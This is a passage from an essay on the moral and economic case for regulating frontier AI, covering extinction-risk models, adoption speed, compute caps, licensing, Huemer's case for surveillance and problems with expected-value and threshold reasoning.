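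If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and society should keep using the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

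Medical progress raises the extinction risk that can be justified. In a second model, that risk comes all at once. Under the assumption that led society to stop after four and a half years, growth of 10% justifies a one-time risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%, because people who are already rich gain little from extra consumption but still gain much from extra years of life.

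These models are welfarist, and they don't account for a person who simply refuses to gamble. Jones points out that poor people would accept larger risks than rich people, since they have more to gain from growth, but a single rule has to cover both. He also admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

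In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much society should pay to lower the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

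One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), so the license in the example would cost little by comparison. But the result may also be a reason to pay for safety research rather than restrict anyone. Huemer would object that taxes are coercive too. Taxes would at least spread the burden over millions of people, whereas a developer who is refused a license bears most of her burden alone.

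### How fast to go

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, and half of the industries using the technology by then could not give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so waiting has value. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities.

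Companies adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator could correct this by taxing each industry an amount equal to the expected harm that its companies would not bear themselves. If separate taxes are impractical, the regulator can bar the industries where the technology is most dangerous from using it until the risk has fallen far enough. Neither measure depends on what any company has done, so under the ban a careful company in a dangerous industry would have to wait along with the rest. Someone who thinks burdens should be deserved would call this unfair.

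Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assumed that companies also learn by scaling the technology up, and that they may know things the regulator doesn't. They proved that a limit on how fast a company may scale up, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company has learned privately and however large a share of the gains it expects to keep. This is a strong consequentialist argument for a speed limit over more elaborate taxes. But the limit also holds back a company that has good private evidence that its model is safe.

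Delaying AI development helps only if somebody uses the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) modeled a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its models more capable. The scenario relies on judgments from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. If the laboratory first worked only on safety and then resumed development with a smaller share of its growing computing power, the chance could fall to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This result requires safety research to be reasonably productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

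Gan also distinguishes the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of having a strong model in use. Slowing down doesn't change the risk of each new step, but it prolongs the risk from models already in use, so delay without enough safety research can raise the total risk. The first term of the consequentialist sum would then be negative, and a threshold view couldn't justify the delay either, because the delay would avert no harm.

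In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modeled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. Once the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Limiting resources or merging rivals can then sometimes make society better off. A consequentialist might therefore refuse a newcomer a license solely to limit the number of competitors. If the newcomer's model were as safe as its rivals' models, the principle of equal treatment would count strongly against the refusal.

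### Huemer's case for tyranny

Extinction is a hard case for anyone who puts liberty ahead of results. Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) sets out an argument for an intrusive state that even he found hard to answer. It starts with a calculation. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, the number of future lives is

8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion.

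A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this century therefore loses 100 million lives in expectation. Most people would laugh at someone who worried about such a small risk.

Huemer expects such risks to multiply because technology lets people do more at less cost, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, he thinks a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, for instance with a cheap device for designing viruses, and that somebody among 8 billion people will want to.

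He considered three solutions. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not foresee them all. People could build defenses, but destroying things usually takes fewer resources than protecting them. Or everyone, including officials, could live under constant observation. He also left a blank space and asked readers to fill it with a better idea. When one reader suggested raising children to be more responsible, he replied that culture already makes murder rare, but not rare enough for a world in which anyone could kill everyone.

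An AI license is a restriction on a particular technology, which is far milder than watching everybody. It may work while only a few companies can train the most capable models. If those models became cheap enough for anyone to train, a license would have to cover millions of people, and enforcing it would be more like the constant observation Huemer fears.

His calculation also undermines the condition he set in the lifeboat case that the benefits be much larger than the harms. In an earlier example, refusing the developer a license was expected to save ten lives and lose eight, so Huemer would have granted it. But if the refusal also lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save another 100,000 future lives in expectation. By this reasoning, the benefits of almost any restriction look much larger than the harms and exceed any threshold set in lives. Only his other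 conditions, on evidence and necessary force, would still limit the agency.

Some people deny that preventing future people from existing is a loss on this scale. If we count only the people alive now, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk falls from 100 million lives to 8,000, but the expected loss from a 1% risk is still 80 million. A strict defender of non-coercion would have to accept that 1% risk if the only way to remove it were to threaten a developer who had done nothing wrong.

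### Problems with expected value

The same arithmetic is awkward for consequentialists. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet the expected loss is 100,000 lives at the first probability and 100 at the second. Someone who wants to ban home computers can always suggest a probability large enough to justify the ban, and there may be no evidence against that estimate.

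Estimates of larger probabilities are unreliable too. Suppose officials know only that the risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 5%. They do $250 billion worse than they could have if they choose the license and the risk is 5%, and $550 billion worse if they choose the cap and the risk is 1%. A cautious official might choose the license because its worst mistake is smaller. But if the risk might be as high as 10%, the worst mistake with the license grows to $1.25 trillion and the same reasoning favors the cap, so even cautious officials have to decide which probabilities to take seriously.

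A threshold view needs the same estimates, plus a threshold. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any such threshold is arbitrary and has strange effects. If it is permissible to kill an innocent person to save 1,000 others but not to save 999, someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. With the thresholds used above, the license is wrong at a risk of 2.4%. If a reckless company then trains a model that raises the risk to 2.5%, it becomes permissible for officials to refuse licenses to careful developers as well.

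A consequentialist's cutoffs are less troubling because the license and the cap are equally good at 3.75%, so a small error there loses almost nothing. At 2.4%, the threshold view forbids a license that would gain $810 billion, yet it allows the license after a change of a tenth of a percentage point. A defender of the threshold view can answer that moral limits are often vague. Nobody knows exactly how late a guest must be to be rude, but an hour is rude and a minute isn't. This is a fair answer for ordinary life, but legislators have to set an exact number.

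Controls can also do irreversible harm. A government that can shut down most of the world's AI chips might use that power to rule forever. If that would be as bad as the catastrophe itself, a 3% chance of it has an expected cost of $3 trillion, rather than the $300 billion in the example. At an initial risk of 5%, the cap averts exactly $3 trillion of damage, so society is left with a net loss of $600 billion, the cap's running cost. When one of Huemer's readers objected that states are themselves an existential risk, he agreed but pointed out that this doesn't protect anyone from dangerous individuals.

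Acemoglu and Lensman recommend adopting the technology slowly because some industries may be unable to give it up. The same argument applies to the controls. If a legislature can repeal a licensing requirement but nobody can remove a government that controls the chips, that is a reason to try licensing first. The argument also favors powers that expire unless officials justify them again, like the FRONTIER Act's final orders.

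### Firm rules for the sake of results

Fear of abuse leads some utilitarians to defend rules and rights almost as firmly as believers in fairness do. Robert Goodin argued in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private individuals. Officials seldom know how a policy will affect a particular person, but they often know how it will affect most people, so they have to work with general rules. A compute threshold is such a rule, since officials may be unable to predict what one model will do and still know that larger models tend to be more dangerous.

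Russell Hardin also started from the limits of people's knowledge in *Morality within the Limits of Reason* (1988). Nobody has the information or the time to work out all the effects of each act, and those effects often depend on what others do. People therefore need institutions, which protect them partly through rights. On this view, a developer can have a firm right to a license if she meets the published conditions, and an official may not withhold it just because he thinks doing so would produce a better result.

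Officials who think of such rules as mere tools may drop them whenever something else seems better. If only a few people know that the rules are tools, an elite is hiding the real standard from everyone else. Miklós and Tanyi (2024) answer in *Consequentialism and Its Demands* that institutions can have public procedures for changing their rules and can make changes difficult, as constitutions do. They also think a person can sincerely follow a rule in daily life and examine its purpose on other occasions. An official could then apply the licensing rules as written and ask Congress to change them if they worked badly.

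Institutional utilitarianism agrees with fairness only while fair rules have good results. Suppose Congress considers requiring a court to approve every shutdown under the compute cap. The requirement lowers the chance of abuse from 3% to 1%, which saves $200 billion, but it also slows officials down, so the cap removes 58% of the risk instead of 60%. If the initial risk is 5%, the delay costs $100 billion and an institutional utilitarian supports the requirement, but if the risk is 20%, the delay costs $400 billion and he opposes it. On this view, developers lose their right to a court's approval once the risk passes 10%, even though officials are no more trustworthy than before.

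Consequentialists could reply that frightened people overestimate risks, so Congress should establish the right to a hearing in advance and make it hard to repeal. That would make the right more secure, but they would still defend it only if entrenching it did more good than harm. Protecting a small or unpopular group might do very little good in total. If officials mistreated three companies that few people used or cared about, the total harm could be too small to justify giving them a hearing.

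A defender of the threshold view might also give up the court's approval at 20%. But if officials then shut down a harmless model by mistake, she would think the state owed its developer compensation, or at least an admission of the mistake. The institutional utilitarian would pay the developer if that encouraged others to cooperate with the agency, and would otherwise spend the money where it did more good.
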